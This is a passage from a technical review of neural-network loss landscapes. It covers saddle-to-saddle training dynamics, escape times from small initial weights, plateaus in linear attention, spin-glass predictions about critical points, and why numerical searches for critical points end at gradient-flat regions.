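| 2 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2.2 |

The loss starts near 7 and falls to 2.5, then to 0.5 and finally to zero. It is 2.5 at the critical point where the network reproduces only the strongest direction, and 0.5 at the one where it reproduces only the two strongest. From c₀ = 10⁻⁶, the first two rises nearly overlap. Making c₀ a million times smaller roughly doubles the waiting times but doesn't change how long each rise takes, so the plateaus are easier to see.

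Saxe and colleagues assumed that the initial weights already lie along the target's directions, but Zhang and colleagues prove that small random weights turn towards the strongest direction. Near the origin, the part of a unit's weights that lies along a direction of strength s grows as e^(st), so the part along the strongest direction grows fastest. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time they reach ordinary size along the strongest direction, everything else has a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two greatest strengths. For strengths of 3 and 2, this is 0.1 when ε is 0.001 and 0.01 when ε is 0.000001. The weights along other directions are therefore far from negligible unless the initial weights are tiny or the strengths differ a lot.

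The same reasoning applies at later saddles to the remaining part of the target, but only as a heuristic. According to Zhang and colleagues, theorists have proved the whole sequence from small initial weights only for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. For fully connected linear networks, results for the whole sequence still require aligned initial weights.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the account on real images. They trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two MNIST digits apart, starting from weights with a standard deviation of one millionth. The loss dropped twice. One more singular value of the incoming weight matrix grew at each drop, while the third stayed near zero. In the linear case, the strength that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. The second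 plateau was longer for 3 and 5, as the growth equation implies.

After the first drop in the loss of a linear network, the hidden units' incoming weight vectors are all multiples of the same vector, so a single unit could replace them all. After the second drop, two units would be enough. The effective width rises by one with each drop, although no particular unit takes on the new direction.

### Why the effective width rises one step at a time

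A perturbation that breaks a single relation between units can lead a network to the next saddle. A random initialization breaks every relation at once, so training stays near the manifold with one more effective unit only if one departure from the saddle outgrows all the others. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

In linear networks, training passes one saddle after another because directions of different strength in the data grow at different rates. All the units take part equally. The other cause is the initial weights, which have this effect in networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights. Examples are units that square their weighted sum and linear attention heads, where key weights multiply query weights. Near the origin, each weight in these networks grows at a rate proportional to a product of two small weights instead of a single one.

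The equation dv/dt = v² is the simplest example of this kind of growth. Its solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is the starting value. Suppose one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008. At t = 999, the first unit has reached 1, while the second is at 1/(1,250 − 999), or about 0.004. The first unit was 25 per cent larger at the start and is now about 250 times larger. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the second unit would have reached 0.8 when the first reached 1. Zhang and colleagues derive the same behaviour for quadratic networks with one output: when one unit reaches ordinary size, all the others are still about as small as at the start. One of the remaining small units then grows, and the process repeats. They conjecture that higher powers separate the units at least as strongly.

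Zhang and colleagues point out that stages caused by the data produce low-rank weight matrices, in which many units share each direction, while stages caused by the initial weights produce sparse matrices, with a few large units and many that are nearly zero. The nearly zero units are easy to remove after training.

Tanh networks fit neither description well. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so the units first line up along one direction, as in a linear network. As the weights grow, the nonlinearity of tanh takes effect, and units whose weights are multiples of one another no longer compute multiples of the same function. Gradient flow then pulls them off the line. Zhang and colleagues could not predict the training of tanh networks after the first drop, and they doubt that such networks generally pass from saddle to saddle.

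### The saddles that training visits

Zhang and colleagues' networks never passed saddles with plain copies of a unit, which have identical incoming weights. On the first intermediate plateau, six kinds of network with one hidden layer showed these patterns instead:

| Network | Incoming weights on the plateau |
|---|---|
| linear, fully connected or convolutional | all units on one line through zero |
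| ReLU, fully connected or convolutional | all active units on one ray from zero |
| quadratic units, linear attention | one large unit, the rest near zero |

The growth equations explain why the units do not become equal. In a linear network near the origin, if two units' weights along the strongest direction start at 0.001 and 0.0008, both weights grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5 to 4. In a quadratic network, the ratio increases.

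In the soft committee machine, by contrast, the units coincide on the plateau. Saad and Solla fix every outgoing weight at 1, so a unit whose incoming weights are zero still receives a gradient, and its weights don't stay at zero. The network's S-shaped activation function also prevents units from staying proportional or linearly dependent. Equality is therefore the only one of the four relations that gradient flow can preserve in this network.

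When one of many silent units becomes active, training breaks a permutation symmetry, because the silent units were all alike. But the saddle at the origin also exists in the network with loss ½(1 − ab)², which has only one hidden unit and nothing to exchange it with. A long plateau at the start of training is therefore not in itself evidence that interchangeable units caused it. On the later plateaus of linear and ReLU networks, the units differ in their weights, and most of them are redundant because scaling a unit's weights only scales its output.

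### What width, data and initial weights change

If Zhang and colleagues are right about the two causes, linear networks and linear attention should respond differently to the same change. They tested this with targets that have three directions or features, whose strengths follow a power law:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| more hidden units or heads | little effect | shorter plateaus |
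| equal strengths in the data | only the initial plateau remains | plateaus shorten but remain |

Adding heads helps because a larger number of random starting values lie closer together, so the next head is less far behind the one that has just grown. In a linear network, extra units all follow the same directions at the same rates. When the directions have equal strengths, a linear network can learn them all at once, but equal strengths do not remove the initial lead that one attention head has over another.

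Training in stages requires initial weights close to a suitable manifold, which is a weaker condition than being close to a saddle. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights of low rank plus a small random disturbance. The loss first fell exponentially and only later went through plateaus followed by S-shaped drops. When the initial weights lay near the manifold with exactly the effective width that the task needed, the loss fell quickly without stages, even though the final weights still had low rank. With ordinary random weights, increasing their size gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate sizes the stages blurred, but the networks still learned roughly in order of complexity.

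### How long the first escape takes

The two-layer calculation gives a waiting time that depends on the logarithm of the initial weights. Deeper networks can wait much longer, and Rawal and DeWeese worked out how much longer, starting from a chain with a single weight in each layer. The first r weights all start at the small value ε, and the others have a product κ of ordinary size. If w is the common value of the small weights, the chain's output for the input x is κwʳx. For inputs of variance 1 whose correlation with the target is Γ, gradient flow gives

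dw/dt = κ(Γ − κwʳ)·w^(r−1).

The factor w^(r−1) is the product of the other r − 1 small weights, through which the gradient has to pass. While w is small, the bracket is almost equal to Γ, so dw/dt ≈ κΓ·w^(r−1). Integrating this from ε up to a threshold ϑ gives the escape time, which is 1/(κΓ) times

- ϑ − ε for r = 1,
- ln(ϑ/ε) for r = 2,
- (ε^−(r−2) − ϑ^−(r−2))/(r − 2) for r = 3 or more.

With a threshold of 0.1 and κΓ = 1, the times are:

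| Number of small layers | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Making the initial weights ten times smaller adds 2.3 time units to the escape time when two layers are small, but multiplies it by about a hundred when four are. With one small layer, the escape time is nearly constant. The exponent does not depend on total depth, so a twenty-layer network with only two small layers still has an escape time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the scale of the small initial weights.

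Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same three kinds of growth hold for full nonlinear networks of any width. In a linear network, the difference between the summed squared weights of neighbouring layers stays constant during training, so small layers must grow together. In a nonlinear network, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a unit's weighted sum and σ is the activation function. For tanh, this quantity is about −⅔z³, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1, so the difference stays almost constant near the saddle. The small layers then grow at comparable rates, the other layers barely move, and the network behaves like the chain.

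The theorem requires a smooth activation function that is zero at zero and has a positive slope there. Tanh and the smooth ReLU variants GELU and SiLU qualify, but ReLU does not. The network must have a single output and train by gradient flow on squared loss. The data must also contain a linear signal, meaning that the average of y·x over the examples is not zero. Γ now denotes the length of this average vector. The theorem does not determine the constant in front of each formula.

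Rawal and DeWeese fitted this constant at one value of ε for each r and used it to predict the escape times at the other values. The predictions closely matched the measured times for one to six small layers. They also held with images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), with class labels as targets, and under stochastic gradient descent. These networks were deliberately started with small layers, so the experiments confirm the formula but do not show that ordinary training has such delays.

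Skip connections provide an independent check. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks with a connection that bypassed two layers, a connection that bypassed one, or no such connection. Networks learned faster when more layers were bypassed, because the weights in those layers could stay near zero while the others grew. In terms of the chain, bypassing two layers leaves only two small weights on the shortest path to the output, so the power law becomes a logarithm.

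### What the network has learned after the first escape

Units can leave the origin without specialising. Rawal and DeWeese consider teachers that sum several nonlinear features, each responding to one input direction. Near the origin, the student is almost linear, so only the linear part of each feature affects it. These parts add up to a single vector, and the student grows only along that vector. Its overlaps with the features therefore rise together, in fixed ratios that depend on the teacher and the data but not on the initial weights.

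Because the features combine as vectors, they can also cancel. When two features are equally strong and the inputs vary equally in all directions, Γ is proportional to the cosine of half the angle between the features. Increasing the angle from 90° to 170° reduces Γ by a factor of eight and lengthens the plateau by the same factor. Escape times predicted from Γ across 18 conditions had a typical error of 0.8 per cent. Adding the features' strengths while ignoring their directions gave an error of 49 per cent.

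Rawal and DeWeese's analysis ends once the weights leave the neighbourhood of the origin. The student still has to learn the nonlinear remainder of each feature, which may involve further plateaus that they do not describe. Saad and Solla's plateau occurs in this later stage. The first escape has no separate stages because the network has one output. With several outputs, the correlation between inputs and targets is a matrix with several singular directions, and the weights can grow along these at different rates, as in the linear example.

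If the target has no linear part, Γ is zero and the formula does not apply. Exclusive-or with inputs coded as 1 and −1 is an example, because the target is the product of the two inputs (up to sign) and is uncorrelated with each of them. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies the general case, where the target is the product of k of the D inputs. A network can compute this function with a number of tanh units proportional to k. But the paper proves that, for a broad class of training methods that receive gradients with a fixed amount of noise, the first layer must start with a number of distinct features that grows at least as D^(k−2). For k = 4, doubling the number of inputs quadruples this minimum. So training does not always find a function early just because it needs few units, and we can order the stages by counting units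 only when the gradient reveals each stage in turn.

### Deep ReLU networks

ReLU has a kink at zero, so a deep ReLU network has no Hessian or Taylor series at the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) use scaling instead in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. Doubling every weight in a network with L layers multiplies the output by 2^L, and near the origin the change in the loss scales in the same way. If the initial weights are small enough, their direction settles while they are still tiny. They then grow along that direction, called an escape direction. As in a chain with L small weights, the waiting time depends logarithmically on the initial size for two layers and scales as the initial size to the power −(L − 2) for more.

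Their main theorem shows that, in the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of deeper layers are close to rank one and the units' weighted sums are mostly non-negative, so ReLU leaves them almost unchanged. The ratio of the second singular value to the first in layer ℓ is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4), so ℓ must grow sixteenfold to halve the bound. If the escape speed is half the maximum that the data could allow, the theorem implies nothing about layers before roughly the 450th. It is therefore better evidence for a tendency in very deep networks than for the behaviour of networks with ten layers.

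Layers near the input can keep a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues construct a data set for which the fastest escape has a first weight matrix of rank two, followed by matrices of rank one. In linear networks and networks with smooth activation functions, by contrast, every layer has rank one during the first escape. They therefore propose measuring complexity by the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of values through which the network could pass all its information at some intermediate point. They conjecture that this number rises from one saddle to the next, but their proofs cover only the first escape. Gradient flow may also settle on an escape direction that is not the fastest.

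Leaving the origin in a low-rank direction biases training towards simple solutions, which can prevent it from reaching a global minimum, not just delay it. Bantzis and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite work on ReLU networks with one hidden layer in which units gathered along a few directions and then failed to spread out again, although the best solution needed units pointing in all directions.

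### Growing a network unit by unit

Several theorists describe training from small weights as a procedure that adds units to a smaller network. *Alternating gradient flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for networks with one hidden layer. In Rawal and DeWeese's summary, small units first turn slowly towards useful directions, and then one of them grows rapidly. The procedure repeats these two phases and predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss. Zhang and colleagues regard their work as explaining why gradient descent resembles this procedure.

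Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, extend the idea to deeper networks whose output scales as a power of the weights. They prove that when some units are silent at a saddle, a network that starts close enough stays nearby for a long time. The silent units' weights stay small but turn towards a particular direction. When units raised their weighted sums to the second or a higher power, the first escape typically activated only one unit per layer. With ReLU, several units per layer became active, but their weights had rank one. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' distinction between growth of units and growth of directions.

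An example from Kumar and Haupt suggests why later saddles can be easier to leave than the origin. Their network has two hidden layers of units that square their weighted sums. Near the origin, its output scales as the seventh power of the weights' size, because the first layer's weights enter to the fourth power, the second layer's to the second and the last layer's to the first. Once each hidden layer has an active unit, the silent units can connect to it, and the leading effect of their weights is of third order. By the scaling argument for ReLU networks, the escape time for weights of size δ then grows as 1/δ instead of 1/δ⁵.

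In Kumar and Haupt's experiments, networks that left one such saddle went on to another, and the units that had stayed silent did not become active until the network reached the next one. They could not prove this. They turned the pattern into a training method called Neuron Pursuit, which first trains a network with one unit in each hidden layer. It then repeatedly adds units at chosen places with chosen weights and trains the whole network again. Experiments showed that networks can learn this way, but they did not establish that ordinary gradient descent follows the same sequence.

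### Attention heads

In linear attention, a head contributes to the output through the product of its key, query and value weights. A head that starts with small weights of size ε therefore behaves like a chain of three weights, and its escape time should grow as 1/ε. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on small synthetic tasks and found the expected steps. During the intermediate plateau, one head had large weights and the other heads' weights were close to zero. By the end of training, two heads were active. A small linear transformer, with one attention layer followed by two fully connected linear layers, also learned in stages.

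This account explains an earlier puzzle about linear attention. Researchers had attributed the lengths of the plateaus to certain eigenvalues of the data, yet the plateaus remained when those eigenvalues were equal. If differences between the heads' initial weights cause the plateaus, equal eigenvalues should not remove them. Models with more heads also have shorter plateaus, which supports this account.

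The evidence for practical transformers is less direct. The theory of growth near the origin does not carry over to standard softmax attention, whose heads still contribute to the output when their key and query weights are zero. Rawal and DeWeese cite reports of stepwise loss curves in vision transformers and convolutional networks. The steps appeared or faded as researchers changed the scale of the initial weights or the strength of feature learning. One would expect this dependence if training passed near saddles, but the loss curves do not identify the saddle or show which heads contributed nothing there. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that transformers with skip connections might add whole layers as they learn. They cite experiments in which large transformers kept their performance after researchers removed up to half of their deeper layers and trained them a little more.

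### When the stages vanish

Some networks have no intermediate saddles, so the initial plateau is the only one. A linear network with a single output needs only one unit, because one set of incoming weights can represent any linear function. Training therefore goes straight to the solution after leaving the origin. The same is true of linear attention if a single matrix replaces each head's separate key and query matrices.

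Large random weights also remove the staircase, because they place the network far from every manifold of low effective width. In very wide networks with large initial weights, training can enter the lazy regime, where each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The loss is then nearly convex along the path of training, and no saddle slows training. Errors along different directions shrink exponentially, each at its own rate. At rates of 3, 2 and 1, the errors after one time unit are 5, 14 and 37 per cent of their initial values. The network still learns the strongest direction first, but all directions start improving at once and the loss falls fastest at the beginning. Learning simple parts of a task early is therefore not enough to show that training has passed saddles.

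Width alone does not produce the lazy regime, since adding units to linear networks with small weights hardly changed their plateaus. Bantzis and colleagues describe training as lazy with larger initial weights, transitional with smaller ones, and moving from saddle to saddle only with still smaller ones. Some functions can be learned only outside the lazy regime, so using it to avoid saddles can limit what the network learns.

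Xavier and He initialisation, the standard recipes for initial weights, keep signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer. Rawal and DeWeese had to multiply such weights by ε to create their small layers. A network initialised with the unmodified recipes has no such layers, so the very long waits in their formula do not apply to it.

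## Searches for saddles and minima in real networks

Exact theories of training apply only to simple networks or special starting weights, so they cannot show how common saddles are on the loss surface of an ordinary network. Drawing on the physics of random functions, Dauphin and colleagues predicted that nearly all critical points with a high loss would be saddles, and that local minima would have losses close to the lowest possible. They tested this by searching for critical points on the loss surfaces of small image-recognition networks.

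### What random functions predict

In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) calculated how many critical points of each index a Gaussian random function has at each height. Such a function gives every point in an N-dimensional space a random height from a normal distribution, with similar heights at nearby points.

As a rough estimate, if the signs of the Hessian's N eigenvalues were independent coin flips, one critical point in 2ᴺ would be a minimum, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of them for N = 100. But the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, because two of them rarely lie close together. In a random symmetric 2 × 2 matrix of the standard Gaussian kind, both eigenvalues are positive with probability 0.146, not 0.25. In a large matrix, the eigenvalues spread out in an almost fixed shape, a semicircle centred on zero.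 The probability that all are positive then shrinks as e^(−cN²) for some constant c, much faster than 2⁻ᴺ.

The Hessian of a random function differs from such a matrix in that its diagonal entries, the curvatures along the separate axes, tend to be high or low together. The whole semicircle can therefore shift left or right without changing shape, which is far more likely than a change of shape. Bray and Dean's formulas imply that about e⁻ᴺ of all critical points are minima, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for N = 100. Minima are thus rarer than in the coin-flip estimate, but far more common than in the e^(−cN²) case.

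Coin flips also miss the connection with height. At a lower critical point, the semicircle usually lies further to the right, so fewer eigenvalues are negative. At some threshold height its left edge reaches zero, and below that almost all critical points are minima. The formulas give these values for the most likely index:

| Share of the way from the average height down to the threshold | Most likely index |
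|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

Close to the threshold, the index is proportional to the 3/2 power of the distance to it. The exponent comes from the semicircle, whose density rises as the square root of the distance from its edge. The area of a thin slice at the edge therefore grows as the 3/2 power of the slice's width.

The calculation puts most minima within a narrow range of heights, at or somewhat above the threshold. Dauphin and colleagues conclude from these results that almost every local minimum is nearly as good as the global one, which is slightly stronger than the calculation supports. A larger domain contains more minima, including a few exceptionally deep ones, so the typical minimum can still lie well above the lowest point.

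A Gaussian random function has no interchangeable variables, so its saddles do not come from permutation symmetry. Saddles can also outnumber minima in a highly symmetric problem. In *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, Brito (2026) analyses a single neuron with N inputs that learns one of N hidden features in its data. The symmetry is between the features rather than between hidden units. There are 2N equally good minima and on the order of 3ᴺ saddles. With 20 features, there are 40 minima and about 3.5 billion saddles.

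Learning time in this model grows much more slowly than the number of saddles. It is proportional to N²/log N or N³/(log N)², depending on how the features are distributed. How closely the random starting weights match the nearest feature determines the learning time, because the gradient is very weak when the match is poor. The number of saddles is therefore a bad measure of how hard training is, even when saddles cause the delay.

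### From random functions to networks

Dauphin and colleagues had no theoretical reason to expect that neural networks would behave like random functions. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to provide one by deriving a random function from a ReLU network.

They write the network's output as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. If all the units along it are active, it contributes the input multiplied by all the weights on the way, and otherwise it contributes nothing. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and one output has 2,500 paths. The derivation then needs several assumptions:

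- Each path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although in a real network all the paths from one pixel share that pixel's value.
- Each path is active with the same probability, whatever the input.
- The network has relatively few distinct weights, and all their combinations occur about equally often along the paths.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model that physicists use for magnets with irregularly aligned spins. The loss is a polynomial in which every product of H weights has its own random coefficient, where H is the number of layers of weights.

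Mathematicians had already worked out where the critical points of this polynomial lie. In a large system, every critical point with only a few negative eigenvalues lies in a narrow band just above the global minimum. The lowest part of the band contains only minima, the next part also contains saddles with one negative eigenvalue, and so on upwards. For three layers of weights, solving the published formula gives −1.657 for the global minimum and −1.633 for the top of the band, on a scale where the average loss is 0, so the whole band is within 1.5 per cent of the best possible value. Any critical point above the band almost certainly has many negative eigenvalues.

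The assumptions are the weak part of the argument. The first also removes permutation symmetry, because swapping two hidden units changes the loss if every path has its own random coefficient. The model therefore cannot describe saddles that come from interchangeable units. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether theorists could drop some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU units and found both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass model. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer tries to derive networks from spin glasses, and treats spin-glass functions as convenient examples of complicated surfaces.

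Choromanska and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, using 1,000 random starts. After rescaling, the losses on test images varied less in the larger networks, as the losses of simulated spin glasses did in larger systems. However, the theory is about training loss, and the correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 in the smallest networks to 0.41 in the largest. The experiments also could not test the structure that the theory describes, which requires at least two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the model's polynomial is quadratic, and a quadratic function on a sphere has no poor minima.

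They checked for saddles directly by computing the Hessian at the end of training in networks with 10 to 100 hidden units. Every end point was either a minimum or a saddle with an index (the fraction of directions that curve downward) of about 0.01. Even this small fraction can include many directions. A network with 100 inputs and 25 hidden units has 2,500 incoming weights, so an index of 0.01 means that at least 25 directions curve downward.

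Those directions did not seem to harm training much. Choromanska and colleagues compared gradient descent with simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and does not use the gradient, so a vanishing gradient cannot stall it. Gradient descent performed at least as well. They concluded that poor saddles had not trapped training in their experiments. This is evidence against the larger claim about saddles, at least for small networks on an easy task.

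### The first searches for critical points

Measuring how index and loss are related requires finding critical points of every kind, but gradient descent moves away from saddles. Dauphin and colleagues therefore used Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles. This is a drawback in optimisation but useful for finding critical points. At each step, the method approximates the gradient by a linear function of the weights and jumps to the point where that function is zero. On the surface x² − c·y², the approximation is exact, so a single step leads from any starting point to the saddle at the origin.

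For MNIST, they used small networks and 10 × 10 pixel images. They first trained a network 20 times, then ran 200 searches. Half started from random weights, and the other half started from the weights of a randomly chosen training run after up to 20 passes through the data, with a little noise added. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 three-layer tanh networks for 10 to 300 passes and started a search from each.

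On both data sets, the index rose with the loss, and the points lay close to a single curve. There were no minima at high losses. The eigenvalue distribution shifted towards negative values as the loss increased, which also agreed with the theory, but it was not a semicircle. A large share of the eigenvalues were close to zero, which Dauphin and colleagues interpreted as a sign of plateaus around the critical points.

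They did not report how small the gradient had to be before they accepted a point as critical. No numerical search reaches a gradient of exactly zero, so without knowing the cut-off, a reader cannot tell how close to zero the searches came.

In *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, Pennington and Bahri (2017) made a more specific prediction by modelling the Hessian itself. They derived that, for critical points of small index, the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the loss, the same exponent that Bray and Dean had found. Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported this. They used a different search method, minimising the size of the gradient instead of the loss, and accepted points whose squared gradient norm (the sum of the squared slopes) was below 10⁻⁶.

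Their model combines two random matrices, and a short calculation shows why. For squared loss and one output, the Hessian is

average of s·sᵀ + average of e·S,

where e is the error on one example, s lists the slopes of the network's output along each weight, and S is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. The first part never has negative eigenvalues. All downward curvature comes from the second part, which is proportional to the errors and must fade as they shrink.

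This makes it likely that the index falls with the loss at ordinary points too, not only at critical ones. The smallest linear network, with loss ½(1 − ab)², is an example. Suppose training moves away from the origin with both weights equal to t:

| t | Loss | Eigenvalues | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 and −1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.64 and 0.08 | 0% |

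Only the first of these points is critical, but the negative eigenvalue shrinks and then disappears as the loss falls. A graph of index against loss can therefore have the expected shape even if none of its points are critical.

### A network whose critical points are known

In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019) tested the search methods on a network whose critical points are known from theory. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. Theirs was linear, with 16 inputs, four hidden units and 16 outputs, and the data varied along 16 independent directions with variances from 1 to 16. As in the linear networks of Baldi and Hornik's theorem, each critical point corresponds to a set of directions that the network reproduces, and with four hidden units it can reproduce at most four. Of the 2,517 possible sets, the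 one with the four greatest variances gives the global minimum, and the rest give saddles.

They ran 150 searches with each of three methods: a version of Newton's method based on that of Dauphin and colleagues, a newer variant called Newton-MR, and minimising the gradient's size, as Pennington and Bahri had done. Each method could find true critical points with the correct loss and index. Minimising the gradient's size got stuck in 62.7 per cent of runs, whereas the vast majority of Newton-MR searches reached a squared gradient norm of around 10⁻³⁰.

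The loss and index were accurate when the researchers stopped each search once its squared gradient norm fell below 10⁻¹⁰. With the cut-off of 10⁻⁶ that Pennington and Bahri had used, they were inaccurate, and the errors were largest at low losses. The curve still had the same overall shape. It had that shape even when the researchers skipped the search and plotted points taken directly from the training runs, as one would expect from the structure of the Hessian.

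The searches also gave a biased sample. They started from points along training runs and mostly found critical points with low loss, at which the network reproduces directions with high variance. Adding noise to the starting points, as Dauphin and colleagues had done, reduced the bias only a little. Choosing the starting points evenly over training time, as they also had, gave a more biased sample than choosing them evenly by loss. Bray and Dean had suspected a similar problem in simulations of glasses, where searches had found a linear relation between index and energy instead of the 3/2 power.

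This bias matters for claims about the whole loss surface, such as the claim that poor minima are exponentially rare, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to know what lies near the training path.

### Gradient-flat points

The searches began to fail when the same group moved on to nonlinear networks. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) replaced the linear autoencoder with a nonlinear one and kept the data the same. None of the searches showed the sudden final acceleration typical of Newton's method near a critical point, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger than in the linear case.

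They traced much of the trouble to gradient-flat points, where the gradient is not zero but lies entirely in directions of zero curvature. A small step along the gradient leaves the gradient almost unchanged, so a method that relies on curvature cannot find a step that shrinks it. The Hessian multiplied by the gradient is zero at these points. That product is also the slope of half the squared gradient norm, so the size of the gradient is stationary there and may be at a local minimum.

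Their example with two variables is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The slope along x is x³ − 6x + 9, and the curvature along x is 3x² − 6. The only critical point is the minimum at x = −3, y = 0, where f is 6.25. The point x = √2, y = 0, where f is 47.7, is gradient-flat. The curvature along x and the slope along y are both zero there, but the slope along x is 3.34.

The slope gets steeper just to either side of √2, so a search that tries to reduce the gradient can get stuck there. The plain version of Newton's method does not settle. From x = 2 it jumps to 1.17 and then to 3.04. Frye and colleagues used a practical version that checks each step, and some of its runs ended near √2 with a squared gradient norm of about 10. This is so far below the starting value that it can look like zero on an ordinary graph. Gradient descent does not get stuck at √2, because the surface slopes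 down all the way from there to −3.

### Repeating the search on MNIST

For the main experiment, Frye and colleagues used an autoencoder with two hidden layers of 8 and 16 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. They kept the network to about 550 weights because the computation needed for accurate Newton steps grows quickly with network size. They ran 100 searches with Newton-MR, the method that had worked best on the linear network, and gave each one 500 steps.

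Only 14 per cent of the searches ended with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰ and so had probably found a critical point. Another 28 per cent ended in a gradient-flat region, where all or nearly all of the gradient lay in flat directions. The remaining 58 per cent ended at points that were neither critical nor gradient-flat. In 99 of the 100 searches, at least half of the gradient lay in flat directions at some point during the search, by the paper's measure.

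A small gradient did not guarantee a critical point. One search ended at an almost perfectly gradient-flat point with a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, lower than any value during training. Pennington and Bahri's cut-off of 10⁻⁶ fell in the middle of the values at which these failed searches ended.

Frye and colleagues then took the flattest point from each search and plotted its index against its loss. As in the earlier graphs, the index rose with the loss along a curve, and there were no minima at high losses. But most of these points were not critical, and the few that probably were did not fit the curve. They had a low index but a high loss, the same as that of a network whose weights are all zero.

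These exceptions resemble saddles of the three-weight chain with loss ½(1 − abc)². When b and c are zero, that network outputs zero for every input, and most entries of the Hessian are zero. Deep networks have many such weight settings, so a saddle can have a high loss and a low index for reasons unrelated to random functions.

The searches failed in a similar way on a classifier trained on the same images. About 90 per cent of them passed through a strongly gradient-flat region, although fewer ended in one. A third network was trained to memorise random labels for 50 images of the digits 0 and 1, and most searches again failed to reach a small gradient. One search found a poor local minimum with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, the loss from giving each label a probability of one half. With ordinary training, the same network classified at least 48 of the 50 images correctly.

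The penalty on large weights can explain this third network's poor minimum. The network had two hidden layers and no biases, so near the origin its outputs and its fit to the data change only at third order in the weights, while the penalty grows at second order. The origin is therefore a local minimum with a loss of exactly ln 2, and the search probably ended there. Without the penalty, the origin would be a degenerate critical point. As with exclusive-or, a small change to the loss can turn a different kind of critical point into a minimum.

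### What the failed searches leave standing

Frye and colleagues' results remove most of the numerical support for the claim that high-loss critical points in neural networks are saddles. They could not repeat Dauphin and colleagues' search exactly because the published description left out too many details, but a similar method performed poorly when they tried it. If the earlier searches also ended mostly at points that were not critical, their graphs show how curvature changes with loss in general, rather than at critical points specifically. The indices Pennington and Bahri observed also differed somewhat from their predictions, and Frye and colleagues suggest that gradient-flat points may explain part of the difference.

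The claim could still be true, because a failure to find critical points is not evidence that poor minima are common. Proofs show that such minima exist in many networks, but not that training ends in them, and Frye and colleagues accept that good starting weights and optimisers may avoid them. The random-function theory still holds for random functions, but there is no reliable measurement of whether real networks resemble them.

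Homotopy methods may work better. They start from a problem with known solutions and gradually transform it into the one of interest, and they are not necessarily drawn to gradient-flat regions. Coetzee and Stonick used one to trace the critical points of exclusive-or. Zero eigenvalues cause difficulties for these methods too. Adding a suitable penalty to the loss can remove the zero eigenvalues, but it also changes the surface, more so in networks with many surplus weights. ReLU networks pose a further problem because their loss has kinks, where the gradient can jump from one value to another without passing through zero, so there may be no critical point to find.

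### Eigenvalues of the Hessian in trained networks

One can compute the Hessian's eigenvalues at any point, so measuring them doesn't require finding a critical point first. Frye and colleagues cite Sagun and others (2017) and Ghorbani and others (2019), who found that neural network Hessians generally have many eigenvalues at or near zero, especially when the network has more weights than the task requires. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2020) proves that every critical point of a very wide network is degenerate, and gives lower bounds on the number of zero eigenvalues.

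A Newton search fails when a substantial part of the gradient lies in flat directions, where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Zero eigenvalues alone do not make it fail. The linear autoencoder also has them at its critical points, because one layer's weights can change in a way that the next layer exactly undoes, yet the searches succeeded there. Copying a hidden unit creates lines of critical points, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along each line, but this alone does not make a search fail either. Larger networks have more flat directions, so Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be even more common in them.

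Flat directions also limit what we can conclude from the textbook picture of a saddle. Dauphin and colleagues analysed how optimisers behave near saddles without zero eigenvalues, although they had measured a large concentration of eigenvalues near zero. If every critical point of a wide network is degenerate, their analysis describes only the curved directions, and higher derivatives determine what happens along the flat ones.

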